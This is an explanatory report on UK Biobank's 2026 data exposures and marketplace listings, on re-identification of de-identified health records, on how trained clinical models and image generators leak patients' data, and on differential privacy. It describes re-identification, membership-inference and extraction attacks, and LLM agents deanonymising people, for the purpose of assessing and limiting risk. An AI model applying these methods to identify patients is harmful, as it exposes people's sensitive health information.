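Downloaded records were already becoming public in another way. Many journals require authors to publish their analysis code, and some UK Biobank researchers posted participants' records along with it on sites such as GitHub. This is easy to do by accident. A notebook file can store the tables that its code printed, and a code repository keeps old versions of files, so records deleted from the latest version may remain in earlier ones.

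The Guardian reported on these exposures on 14 March 2026. Rory Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, told participants that their personal information was safe and that there was no evidence of anyone being "unwillingly identified". According to Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website*, UK Biobank confirmed that researchers had accidentally published de-identified data on dozens of occasions. Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute says in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security* that there were hundreds of public leaks in a year. UK Biobank and Rocher may be counting different things, but even dozens of incidents are too many to blame on one careless researcher.

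UK Biobank responded by adding checks on shared code rather than discouraging it. Its *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* gave researchers until 30 April 2026 to search their old repositories and register their accounts on code-sharing sites. They must now take a training module and run an audit tool before posting anything new. Every day, software searches the main sites for material related to UK Biobank and scans every version of each file for signs of participant data, such as ID numbers. AI agents then read the suspicious repositories to judge whether the data are real. If the researcher does not remove the data, UK Biobank can send a copyright takedown notice.

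These measures keep code available for technical reproducibility and should shorten each exposure, but they cannot retrieve copies made before the takedown. Separating the code from the data is the more lasting remedy, because researchers cannot accidentally upload records that are not on their own computers.

### The listings of April 2026

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, apparently in China, emailed UK Biobank to report that its data were for sale on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace owned by Alibaba. In June, UK Biobank's Oversight Committee, made up of people already involved in the charity's governance, published an account of what followed. Staff found more than 160 relevant listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered either help with analysis or summary statistics that anyone could download for free, but three appeared to offer participants' records.

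The first listing advertised tables on all 500,000 participants, including coded diagnoses. UK Biobank staff posed as buyers, got screenshots from the seller, and used them to trace the data to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The lead researcher there reported that a postgraduate student who was not registered on the project had logged in with a colleague's credentials and exported the data.

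The third listing had a similar history. An outside firm working for UK Biobank obtained an extract, and staff traced it to Tongji Hospital, where a temporary employee had used a registered researcher's account.

In the second listing, a screenshot showed participant codes that UK Biobank had issued to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, but the dataset that the hospital obtained from the seller matched a project at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. The committee could not explain the mismatch. It still believes that in all three cases someone altered the records on the platform and then exported them. That explanation fits the borrowed accounts well, but for the second listing it is little more than a guess.

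UK Biobank also believes that nobody bought the data. Alibaba removed the listings after the British and Chinese governments became involved, and no sale is known. But the committee relied heavily on what the hospitals told it and had little chance to check it. At least one seller could supply real records, since UK Biobank's own contractor obtained some. medConfidential (2026) makes a much stronger claim, that the volunteers' detailed health data have "all leaked".

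A minister told the House of Commons that the incident was not a cyber-attack but "a legitimate download" by an accredited organisation. In the House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *UK Biobank Data* (2026), a critic replied that this was the problem, because the platform had allowed the download. The minister's description seems too generous given the committee's findings. The institutions were accredited, but in the two cases with a clear explanation, the person who exported the data was not.

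Some safeguards worked. The records had no names or addresses, and the codes in them let staff trace each listing to a project. But UK Biobank was already paying a firm to monitor the internet and the dark web, and neither the firm nor UK Biobank's other controls had detected the listings. An independent expert who advised the committee concluded that UK Biobank might never have known about them without the email.

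### Closure and nine recommendations

UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April, stopped all running analyses, and emailed 28,582 researchers. It then wrote to about 425,000 participants. By 22 May, 158 had confirmed that they were withdrawing, but many others complained that they had learned of the incident from the news.

The UK Biobank committee made nine recommendations, and the board accepted them all. Under them, a standing committee of the board should hear of any incident within 24 hours, and UK Biobank should be able to contact every participant on the same day. The recommendations also include an outside review of UK Biobank's security, a review of how it vets and punishes researchers, and an in-house security team. The board should reconsider how much risk it will accept, and UK Biobank should commission research, with other data holders, on how easily someone could identify participants.

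The remaining two deal with the data themselves. One is to stop participants' records from leaving the platform, first with manual checks and later with automated ones. The committee thinks the incident "should no longer be possible" once this is done. Output checks would have made a bulk export much harder, but they would not stop someone with a borrowed login from photographing the screen, and a determined user might disguise records well enough to get past the checks.

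The other is to remove the copies that researchers already hold, which will probably be harder. About 1,500 institutions were allowed to download data before August 2024, and some 700 have failed to confirm that they deleted theirs. In April 2026 about 1,200 projects could still keep downloaded data, the last of them until April 2027. UK Biobank has a contractual right to check that data were deleted, but an auditor can inspect only the computers that an institution discloses.

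### How far the reopening had got by December 2026

UK Biobank first told researchers to expect the platform back in early May. In the summer, Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, announced a phased return from September. Researchers would be able to run analyses but not export results until a manual checking system with limited capacity arrived later in the year. Automated checks would follow by early 2027, although the oversight report's timetable has them finished between April and June. Only institutions that had completed their training, annual reports and data deletion would regain access.

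The platform was still closed at the end of September. According to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), Collins announced on 22 October that an independent security company had found the platform met its security requirements, and that UK Biobank was waiting for approval from the government and the national bodies that control health data. On 26 November the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invited users to a session on 16 December about the "staged reopening" and what they would be able to take off the platform. The notice suggests that approval had come or was close, but it does not establish that anyone was using the platform again.

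UK Biobank was still not accepting applications for new projects but hoped to resume in late 2026. It expected the next data release in the first half of 2027 (*When will there be any new data releases?*, 2026).

Meanwhile the government had issued guidance for other data holders. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), published on 2 July, applies to government-funded organisations that hold human genomic data. It covers how they should decide who gets access, how those people should reach the data, and what to consider when an application comes from abroad. The Health Research Authority's *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) describes an approach built on secure data environments and the Five Safes. The guidance does not apply to every holder of health records, so it only partly answers Jefferson and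 Smith's call for independent accreditation of all secure environments.

### Can anyone recognise a patient in de-identified data?

A leak does much more harm if someone can put names to the records. In the best-known demonstration, in 1997, Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, obtained hospital data on Massachusetts state employees that included dates of birth, sexes and postal codes but no names. She bought a voter list with the same three details for $20, and only one voter matched the record of the governor, William Weld. Weld was easy to identify because newspapers had reported his collapse and hospital stay. Safe Harbor would have removed the full date of birth and most of the postal code.

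Later tests on real data suggest that such rules reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. In *Risks to Patient Privacy* (2018), Yoo, Thaler and colleagues searched local newspapers for stories about people who had gone to hospital, then looked for those people in statewide hospital data. In Maine 28% of the names matched a single record, and in Vermont 34% did. When the team reduced the detail to the Safe Harbor standard, the figures fell to about 3% and 11%. People whose accidents appear in the news are easier to find than most patients, so these rates do not apply to a whole database.

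*A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) found 14 published attacks, which on average identified about a quarter of the records they targeted. Most of the datasets had not been de-identified to any recognised standard. The one attack on health data that had been de-identified to such a standard identified two people in about 15,000, or 0.013%.

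Other researchers consider such figures falsely reassuring. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (*Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, 2019) estimated that 15 demographic details would be enough to correctly identify 99.98% of Americans. That figure shows how distinctive people are, but an attacker would still need to know the same 15 details about a named person. Employers, relatives and data brokers may know many of them, but a stranger who downloads a file usually will not.

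There is little evidence on UK Biobank itself. Rocher points out that the Guardian's test showed two data points could be enough to find a participant in leaked data. UK Biobank replies that the participant had cooperated, and that it knows of nobody identified without their own help in 14 years. It expresses this as a rate of less than 1 in 500,000, but that counts only the cases it has heard about. Someone who recognised a colleague or a former partner in the data would have no reason to report it. The test does show that a person who already knows a little about a participant may be able to learn much more.

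To de-identify its data, UK Biobank removes names, withholds exact dates of birth, doctors' free-text notes and rare occupations, blurs the faces in brain scans, and gives locations only to the nearest square kilometre, or 10 kilometres in sparsely populated areas. It cannot disguise a genome in the same way, but it considers the risk of re-identification small because an attacker would need a matching sequence from an identified source. However, in *Identifying Personal Genomes by Surname Inference*, Gymrek, McGuire and colleagues (2013) identified nearly 50 people from supposedly anonymous genomes using public genealogy databases and other free information. UK Biobank advises participants to be careful about joining other large genetic databases.

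Language models may change these estimates by reducing the effort needed to search. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Paleka and colleagues showed that AI agents could identify the people behind pseudonymous online accounts, a job that could take a human investigator hours. Those people had written a good deal about themselves. A doctor's narrative about a patient's job, family and accident is closer to that material than a table of blood results, which gives a model much less to search for. Older success rates partly reflect how much effort an attacker was willing to put into identifying each person, so they are probably too low for free text. The UK Biobank committee wants its planned research on re-identification to cover the latest AI models. In the Science Media Centre's collection, the cancer researcher Charles Swanton urges UK Biobank to repeat that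 work regularly, because a single assessment would soon be out of date.

### Contracts, copies and the cost of tighter access

Critics of the download model argue that a contract binds only the people who signed it, but anyone with a copy of the data can use them. This argument does not depend on many patients having been identified, and the 700 unconfirmed deletions and the borrowed accounts support it. Rocher points out that auditing deletion does nothing about data already online. Rocher would go further than the committee and use systems such as OpenSAFELY, where researchers send their code to the data, which can stay within the health service. A shared password would be much less useful on such a system, because there would be no records on the screen to copy.

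One argument researchers make against tighter access is that it does real harm that is hard to see. John Danesh, a Cambridge epidemiologist who sits on UK Biobank's access committee, notes in the same collection that scientists have published more than 18,000 papers with its data, and that delayed discoveries harm patients. During the months the platform was closed, students missed thesis deadlines and funded projects stood still, which gives a crude measure of the harm. But much of it came from the sudden shutdown, and a system with output checks from the beginning would not have caused it.

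The other argument is that nobody has shown how much the extra restrictions improve privacy. No study has compared the harm to patients when researchers download data with the harm when they use secure environments, and a fair comparison would be difficult because most misuse goes unnoticed. But the case for output checks does not depend on a precise estimate. The checks close a route that at least two people appear to have used, and for most studies, which need to take out only tables and charts, they cause only a delay.

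Having to work on the platform would hinder some kinds of research more than others. Louise Thomas, who develops methods for analysing medical images at the University of Westminster, says that her field has to work directly with the scans and that its models can take months to develop and run, which is not feasible on the platform. She warns that the work will stop without an exemption. When the committee reported, about 200 institutions had permission to keep data outside the platform, most of them only until the end of 2026.

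## Can a trained model reveal the patients it was trained on?

A trained model can reveal some of its patients, but how many depends on the type of model and on what the person querying it already knows. A language model trained on identifiable notes reproduced passages from patients' records when given little more than the details on an appointment reminder. Image generators trained on small collections have produced near-copies of real scans. Models trained on coded records have leaked much less. Most of this evidence comes from researchers who trained the models themselves and knew whose records they had used, which an outsider would not know.

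### Why models memorise

A model can use one general rule to fit thousands of training patients who show the same pattern. If a patient has a rare disease or an odd-looking scan, no general rule fits, and the weights may come to encode details of that one record. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) cites a theory that some of this memorization is unavoidable because new patients include unusual cases too, so a model must fit the unusual records in its training data to predict as well as possible.

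Repetition also causes memorisation, and clinical notes are repetitive because doctors copy text from one visit's note into the next. Removing exact duplicates would not solve this. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) found in *The mosaic memory of large language models* that a near-copy of a passage can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy.

In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) tracked memorisation while training a language model to diagnose patients from hospital records. The model's accuracy on new patients peaked at the seventh pass through the data, but the amount of memorised text had already risen substantially by the third or fourth. Developers therefore cannot prevent memorisation just by stopping training before accuracy starts to fall.

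Larger models memorise more. Li, Qian and colleagues prompted two medical models with extracts from the clinical guidelines in their training data, and looked for exact matches of at least 30 tokens (words or parts of words). The model with 7 billion weights produced them in 10% of cases and the one with 70 billion in 22%. This memorisation can be useful, because doctors may well want a guideline's exact wording, but it is harmful when the text is a patient's note.

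### Three kinds of leak

In membership inference, an attacker who already has all or part of a person's record tries to find out whether it was in the training data. Models tend to be slightly more confident about records they were trained on, so the attacker submits the record and compares the model's confidence with that of similar models, called reference models. A single query can be enough. Revealing membership may be harmless if the training data came from the general population. But Knolle and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer, where being in the training data reveals that a person has cancer.

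In an extraction attack, the attacker gets a generative model to reproduce text or images from its training data. With a language model, the attacker supplies the start of a note or some details about the patient, and the model continues the text. With an image generator, the attacker generates many images and searches them for a feature the patient is known to have, such as a swallowed ring. The attacker needs to know enough beforehand to prompt the model, or at least to recognise whose record it has reproduced.

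In attribute inference, the attacker knows some facts about a patient and tries to infer another, such as whether the patient has HIV. This leak is the hardest to measure because a good model can often infer a diagnosis from medicines or test results. A correct answer shows memorisation only if the model does better for patients in its training data than for similar patients outside it.

These attacks need only the model's outputs, not its weights. But someone who holds the weights can also use stronger attacks that examine the model's internal workings. Knolle and colleagues left those attacks out because they consider access to the weights unrealistic when a model is carefully deployed. Publishing the weights gives that access, so tests based on outputs alone may underestimate the risk of a public release.

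### Why the false-positive rate matters

An attacker only needs to be confident about a few people and can ignore the rest. The useful measure is therefore the true-positive rate (the share of people in the training data whom the attack finds) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of people outside it whom the attack wrongly flags).

Suppose an attack finds 5% of members and wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members. How often a flag is right also depends on how many of the candidates are members:

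| Among 100,000 candidates | 1 in 100 is a member | Half are members |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Members correctly flagged | 50 | 2,500 |
| Non-members wrongly flagged | 99 | 50 |
| Share of flags that are right | 34% | 98% |

If p is the share of candidates who are members, the share of flags that are right is p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR), where TPR is the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate. The first column is like searching a city's population, and the second is like searching the patients of one clinic that supplied half its records. If the attack instead found every member but wrongly flagged 5% of non-members, only 17% of its flags would be right in the first case.

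The AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, so it can hide an attack that succeeds on only a few members. An attacker who could identify 5% of members with near certainty, but only guess about the rest, would have an AUROC of about 0.525, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance. Older results may also be too reassuring because the attacks were weaker. According to *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), researchers showed in 2022 that the standard method, introduced in 2017, substantially underestimates leakage.

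### Diagnostic models

Knolle and colleagues argue that even the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate is inadequate for judging an individual's risk, because it still pools everyone's records. They measured each patient's risk separately, using seven datasets of X-rays, mammograms, skin and eye images, heart tracings and emergency records. For each dataset they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients. About 100 models had therefore trained on any given record and about 100 had not, and the team compared the two groups' confidence on that record. They scored each patient by that patient's most exposed record.

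Averaged over all records, the attacks did little better than chance. But every dataset had a small group of highly exposed patients, and for some of them the attacks could tell almost perfectly whether their records were in the training data. Larger models exposed more patients. In the skin images, the share of records with an attack AUROC of at least 0.95 rose from zero for the smallest model to 1 in 1,000 for a much larger one. It reached 1 in 10 when the larger model used more detailed images, which also made its diagnoses more accurate. A much larger collection of chest X-rays showed a similar trend, though the attacks generally succeeded less often.

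These figures are for an attacker who has the patient's record and enough reference models to know what confidence to expect for it. In the emergency records, the team could reliably infer membership for a few patients even from basic information such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs. Pooled figures are useful for estimating how many people a release could expose, but a patient deciding whether to contribute data needs to know their own risk, which the average can badly understate.

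Unusual patients were more likely to be exposed. Mammograms with a finding suspicious of cancer were almost 13 times as common among the most exposed 1% of records as in the whole dataset. In the emergency dataset, records of patients on Medicaid (US public insurance for people on low incomes) were more than twice as common in the most exposed group as overall, and records of Black patients were 31% more common. Small groups tended to be the most overrepresented, but the correlation was only weak to moderate, so group size explains only part of the pattern.

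### Models trained on coded records

Some newer models are trained on patient histories written as sequences of codes for diagnoses, drugs, procedures and tests, and generate plausible continuations. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, tested one such model, EHRMamba2, trained on MIMIC-IV, a newer edition of the Boston hospital database. They removed codes directly related to a sensitive condition from each patient's history and checked whether the model still generated the condition.

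When Tonekaboni and colleagues gave the model only basic demographic details, its AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.62 for infectious disease, substance abuse and mental illness. With the first 50 codes of the patient's record, it rose to between 0.72 and 0.75. These figures alone do not show memorisation, because a model not trained on those patients' records might do as well. In one case, the model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell. The team judged this to be reasonable medical inference.

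To separate the two explanations, they changed the patient's age and left the other codes alone. If a small change in age made the prediction collapse, they took this as a sign that the model had memorised an individual. In the two cases they describe in detail, the model made much the same prediction for people of similar ages, which suggests it had learned a general pattern. This test is weak because a prediction can also change with age for medical reasons. They also ran a membership inference attack on 10,000 records and found no statistically significant difference between patients in the training data and others.

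The team also prompted the model with the patient's age and a diagnosis or procedure that occurred only once in the training data. Two results worried them, but the rare codes in those prompts, one for sedative dependence and one for a mild manic episode, already pointed to the sensitive category, so the results are poor evidence that the model had memorised a rare patient.

Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) designed clearer tests in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*. They trained their own models on 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients and kept other patients aside for comparison. When they gave the model part of a record and asked for the next 100 codes, it did only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points better for training patients than for the others, and only when it was given a long stretch of the record.

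They also tried to extract depression diagnoses for 300 training patients and 300 others. They gave the model just enough of each record to distinguish it from every other record in the training data. When its validation score was best, the model generated the diagnosis in 16.4% of attempts for training patients and 16.8% for the others. For patients with no such diagnosis, it wrongly generated one in 11 to 12% of attempts, so an attacker would have learned almost nothing about anyone's depression from this model.

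In their most sensitive test, the researchers trained a second model after adding a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's record. Because the label is random, a model can predict it better than chance only by memorising it. The AUROC was 0.549 for training patients and 0.500 for other patients, which shows weak memorisation. To check that the test could detect strong memorisation, they deliberately overtrained a model on 1,000 patients, and the AUROC for those patients reached 1.000.

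This is good evidence that the model did not reliably reveal patients under these attacks, but it may not apply to larger models. This model had about 50 million weights, and Knolle and colleagues found that exposure rises steeply with model size. The team also reported mostly averages, which can hide a few exposed patients, although few of the random labels were recoverable with high confidence.

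### Language models trained on clinical notes

In the first well-known test on clinical notes, in 2021, Lehman and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, on notes from MIMIC-III. Using simple attacks, they could not meaningfully recover patients' names together with their conditions. This is reassuring for that model and those attacks, but later models generate whole notes, so there is far more for an attacker to extract.

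Li, Qian and colleagues trained Llama 3, a general language model with 8 billion weights, on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale without removing the identifiers. Its outputs contained 3,192 pieces of identifying information that also appeared in the original records: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. The team then read 200 outputs chosen at random from those that clearly overlapped with the records. They found 98 other sensitive details, such as histories of substance use, that fall outside the usual definition of an identifier.

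The attack assumed that someone already had the beginning of a patient's note. Given 500 tokens, the model reproduced a further passage of at least 30 tokens in 28% of cases, compared with 7% before it was trained on the Yale records. The 7% is presumably due to the many standard phrases in hospital notes. The difference is evidence of memorisation, but an attacker with 500 tokens of a note already knows a good deal about the patient. The count of names may also overstate the harm to patients, since the team's example is a doctor's signature on a report.

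In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) based their tests on what an attacker might plausibly know. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a language model with about 9 billion weights, on 378,035 identifiable notes from 26,948 patients at 192 US family practices. They asked it to write notes about particular patients and checked the output for six sensitive diagnoses: depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder, abortion and HIV.

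For each diagnosis, they compared 200 patients from the training data with 200 others, matched for age, sex and number of notes. About half of each group had the diagnosis. If the model did equally well for both groups, it was inferring the diagnosis from the prompt. If it did better for the training patients, that was evidence of memorisation.

| What the attacker knows | Average AUROC for training patients | Advantage over patients outside the training data |
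|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, job and number of children | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| The same, plus name | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| The same, plus name and some medicines | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor and practice | 0.74 | 0.22 |

A stranger with public information would have learned almost nothing, but someone who had seen an appointment reminder, perhaps a relative or a member of the billing staff, could have learned much more. With details from the reminder, the AUROC was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. Almost 96% of the generated notes contained at least one passage copied from the patient's own records, and those notes drew on an average of nearly three visits.

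Much of the copied text was harmless. Ronaghi and colleagues classified 36% of the copied tokens as templates, such as standard lists of symptoms the patient does not have, and 45% of the copied passages also appeared in other patients' notes. They argue that counting exact matches overstates the harm to patients. A model can also reveal a diagnosis in different words, which exact matching would miss, so they tested for diagnoses separately.

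When the model attributed HIV, bipolar disorder or an abortion to a training patient, it was right at least 98% of the time. That figure depends on the make-up of the test group, as in the membership example. Nearly half of the test patients had HIV, compared with about 1% of the training population. If the model revealed HIV for 30% of the patients who had it and wrongly attributed it to 0.3% of the rest, only about half of its HIV attributions across the whole training population would be right. The test included about 110 training patients without HIV, too few to detect such a small error rate.

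The attacker's knowledge in this study is realistic, but the training set-up favours the attack. The notes still contained names and dates of birth, which an attacker could use to extract information from a patient's record. Every training patient had at least one sensitive diagnosis, and the team tested the model before any chatbot training. De-identification should make the attack harder by removing names and dates of birth, but nobody has yet repeated this test on de-identified notes. The results apply most directly to a hospital that trains a model on identifiable notes and gives its own staff access.

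Other models leak less. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) reports only a small difference between records used in training and other records for Llemr, a model that answers questions about patient records. But further training may not remove what a model has already memorised. Li, Qian and colleagues fine-tuned a medical model on exam questions and found that it retained up to 87% of the passages it had memorised earlier.

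### Image generators

Researchers have proposed sharing artificial scans instead of real ones. The artificial scans are usually made by diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step. Sharing them protects patients only if they are not copies of real scans. *Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data* (2025) reports that, across several collections of medical images, diffusion models had memorised about 37% of the patient data, and 69% of the artificial images were copies of a patient's scan.

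Those figures depend on what counts as a copy. Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models*, count an image as memorised if it preserves one patient's anatomy, even if the model has shifted it, changed its brightness or added noise. This makes sense for brain scans, because the folds of the brain differ enough between people to identify a patient. An audit may find no copies because it used tools designed for ordinary photographs, which can miss them, or because it compared pixels directly, which fails if the image has shifted slightly.

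In *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging*, Dombrowski and Kainz (2026) tested for memorisation by planting distinctive marks in a few training images. If a mark appeared in a generated image with the original patient's anatomy, the model had memorised that scan. If it appeared on different anatomy, the model had learned the mark as a general feature, which would be harmless and even desirable.

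Models trained on more images produced fewer copies. A model trained on 875 chest X-rays produced 47 copies of the marked image among 30,000 artificial ones. With 3,500 training images it produced one copy, and with 7,001 or more it produced none. Smaller models also tended to copy less, but their images were worse and they lost rare features altogether. A model may have memorised training images even when no copies are found, because the sample may have missed them. Dombrowski and Kainz's separate indicator of memorisation remained high for some models that produced no copies.

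Larger training sets gave less protection when users could describe the image they wanted. The team trained a model on 38,493 chest X-rays with their written reports, after adding a mark to 20 images with unusual reports. When they prompted the model with those reports, they found the mark in 195 artificial images, 180 of which also reproduced a training patient's anatomy. When they added the marks to images with common reports instead, none reappeared. A long, specific report can lead a model to reproduce one patient's scan, much as the appointment details did for clinical notes.

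But rarity does not always increase the risk. None of the models in this experiment reproduced a mark planted in only one image, whether the report was common or unusual. A patient with a unique feature may be missing from the artificial data, which protects that patient but makes the data less useful for studying rare diseases. The patients most at risk seem to be those whose unusual features occur several times in the training data and also have an unusual description.

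These audits need the original training images to recognise copies. An outsider without them may be unable to tell a copied scan from an invented one, and would need another scan or some knowledge of the patient to identify the patient. The risk is also unmeasured in some specialties. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) reports that nobody has measured how much dermatology generators memorise.

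### Attacks on released models

Knolle and colleagues also attacked two publicly available chest X-ray models from TorchXRayVision, an open-source library. Their only reference model was an existing one trained on a third dataset, so they did not have to train anything and could run the attack on an ordinary computer. They tried to tell which of 50,000 X-rays each model had trained on, with AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.65.

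This is the most realistic of the experiments, but the members came from one hospital and the non-members from another, so the attack may partly have detected which hospital took the X-ray. Knolle and colleagues expect a real attacker to face similar differences, and caution against comparing these results directly with standard tests. The AUROC of 0.65 also does not show how many patients an attacker could identify with confidence. The attacker would need the patient's X-ray, and would learn only that the patient had been in a large hospital dataset.

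None of these studies documents an outsider extracting a patient's record from a released clinical model. The OECD's *Medical AI Models Expose Privacy Risks for Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, refers to "actual privacy breaches", but it is based on the research by Knolle and colleagues, not on a separate attack. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence of safety, because someone who has downloaded a model can query it in private and has no reason to report what they extract.

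On this evidence, a hospital has the most reason to withhold language models trained on identifiable notes and image generators trained on a few thousand scans or fewer. It has much less reason to withhold a small model trained on coded records. Large diagnostic models fall in between, because they expose few patients on average but can expose some almost completely, especially if being in the training data reveals a disease.

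### Memorisation can affect a patient's later diagnosis

Memorisation can also harm patients when nobody attacks the model. Hospitals often use a model on the population that supplied its training data, so it will make predictions for some patients whose earlier records it was trained on. In *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026), Knolle, Menten and colleagues tested whether this changes the model's predictions. They used four datasets of heart tracings, chest X-rays and emergency records, and split each patient's records into earlier ones for training and later ones for testing. For each dataset they again trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients.

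Including a patient's earlier records in training changed some predictions about the later ones. In a few cases the predicted probability of a condition moved by more than 70 percentage points. When the team divided the models into two groups at random, they found no significant differences. In the largest collection of heart tracings, they detected the effect in predictions for some recordings made more than 25 years after the patient's last training record, although it became rarer and weaker with time.

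The type of model mattered a great deal. For the emergency records, the team compared three kinds of model that predict whether a patient will need admission. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, memorised far more than the other two:

| Model | Training records with a changed prediction | Later records with a changed prediction | Largest change on a later record |
|---|---|---|---|
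| Logistic regression | 0.77% | 0.04% | 1.2 percentage points |
| Neural network | 3.61% | 0.12% | 10.2 percentage points |
| Random forest | 93.53% | 2.25% | 16.7 percentage points |

Worryingly, the predictions had shifted towards the patient's old state of health. When patients returned with a condition that was absent from their training records, models trained on those records were more likely to miss it. The same models were more accurate than they would otherwise have been if the patient's health had not changed.

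Nobody has yet shown that this harms patients in practice. Knolle and colleagues simulated the use of the models without doctors, who might have caught the errors, and divided the records in a way that increased the number of new conditions. Even so, the number of extra missed diagnoses was modest. They expect the number to rise as models grow and train on more of the population, but did not test this.

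The effect already matters for anyone checking a model's accuracy. Testing a model on the next year's admissions at the same hospital can overstate its accuracy, because they include returning patients, and many of those patients' health will not have changed. A fair test would exclude everyone in the training data, but de-identification makes those people hard to find.

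## Can a model or a synthetic dataset be made safe to release, and what does that cost in accuracy?

Developers can train a model so that no single patient's data affects it much, which limits what anyone can learn about that patient from the weights. Strong protection usually lowers accuracy by several points on large image collections, and can make the model useless on small ones. Weaker protection reduces accuracy by almost nothing and has stopped known attacks that rebuild training images, but there is little proof that it would stop others. Artificial patient records are not automatically safe either, and protecting them involves much the same trade-off.

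### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy compares two runs of the same training procedure, one with a patient's data and one without. If both runs would produce much the same models, a released model can reveal little that depends on that patient's data. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, gives the standard definition:

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

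- M is the training procedure, which includes some random noise.
- D and D′ are two datasets that differ in one entry, such as one patient's record.
- S is any set of possible results, for example all the models that would give a certain X-ray a pneumonia score above 90%.
- ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. It limits how many times likelier one entry can make any result: about 2.7 times at ε = 1 and 2,981 times at ε = 8.
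- δ (delta) is a small allowance for results that break this limit. Developers usually set it below one divided by the number of records.

The inequality must hold for every such pair of datasets and every S, so it protects the patient with the most unusual scan as well as the typical patient.

*Privacy at Scale in Networked Healthcare* (2026) converts the privacy budget, ε, into dollars, using the example of a heart patient who is considering joining a trial. The patient's condition adds 2 percentage points to a stroke risk that is 0.01% in the general population. A stroke would cost the insurer $30,000, so an insurer who knew of the condition would add $600 to the premium. If the researchers analyse the trial with ε = 1, its results can raise the insurer's estimate of the patient's stroke risk by at most 0.01% × (e − 1), or about 0.017 percentage points, which would add about $5 to the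 premium. At ε = 8 the limit is almost 30 percentage points, far more than the patient's true risk, so the guarantee no longer protects the patient from the $600 increase.

Two properties make the guarantee useful for releasing models. Nothing anyone does with a released model can weaken it, so it holds even against people who inspect the weights and attacks that nobody has invented yet. Budgets also add up predictably when developers reuse the same data, though the total can be large. Cyffers cites Apple's first use of differential privacy, which the company advertised with a small budget but which allowed a budget of 16 every day.

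Differential privacy limits only what a model reveals because a patient's own data was used in training. The model can still learn that patients taking certain drugs usually have HIV, and predict HIV in someone whose record it was never trained on.

### The limit on membership inference

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let S be all the models that would make the attacker answer "yes, this record was in the training data". If the record was in the data, the chance of a "yes" is the attack's true-positive rate (TPR). If it was not, the chance is the false-positive rate (FPR). Putting these into the inequality gives

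TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

With a negligible δ, the highest possible true-positive rates are:

| ε | If the attack wrongly flags 1% of outsiders | If it wrongly flags 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.016% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.027% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.074% |
| 4 | 55% | 0.55% |
| 8 | No limit | 30% |

At ε = 8 and a 1% false-positive rate, the formula's upper limit on the true-positive rate is 2,981%, so it guarantees nothing. Swapping the two datasets and applying the definition to the answer "no" gives a second limit, but this only caps the true-positive rate at 99.97%. The same budget still gives some protection against an attacker who needs to be nearly certain, as the last column shows.

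In *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, Pathiraja and Reiter (2026) suggest deciding how much an attacker may learn and then converting that limit into ε. They illustrate the method with data from a case-control study. In the simplest case, an attacker's odds can grow by a factor of at most e^ε. If an ethics committee wants an attacker who starts with a 1% suspicion to end with no more than 10%, the odds may grow elevenfold, which allows an ε of about 2.4.

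### How private training works

Ordinary training takes a small batch of records, works out the gradient (the change to the weights that would most quickly reduce the model's errors on the batch), makes a small change in that direction and repeats this thousands of times. The usual private version, called DP-SGD, adds several steps:

1. The software draws a random batch, in which every record has the same small chance of inclusion.
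2. It computes a separate gradient g for each record and clips it. If the gradient is longer than a fixed length C, the software shrinks it to C, multiplying it by min(1, C/‖g‖). Even a very unusual record can then move the weights only so far.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to every component. The noise has a standard deviation of σ × C, where the developers choose σ.
4. It divides the total by the batch size to get an average, and updates the weights.
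5. A program called a privacy accountant works out the total ε so far from σ, the share of records in each batch and the number of steps.

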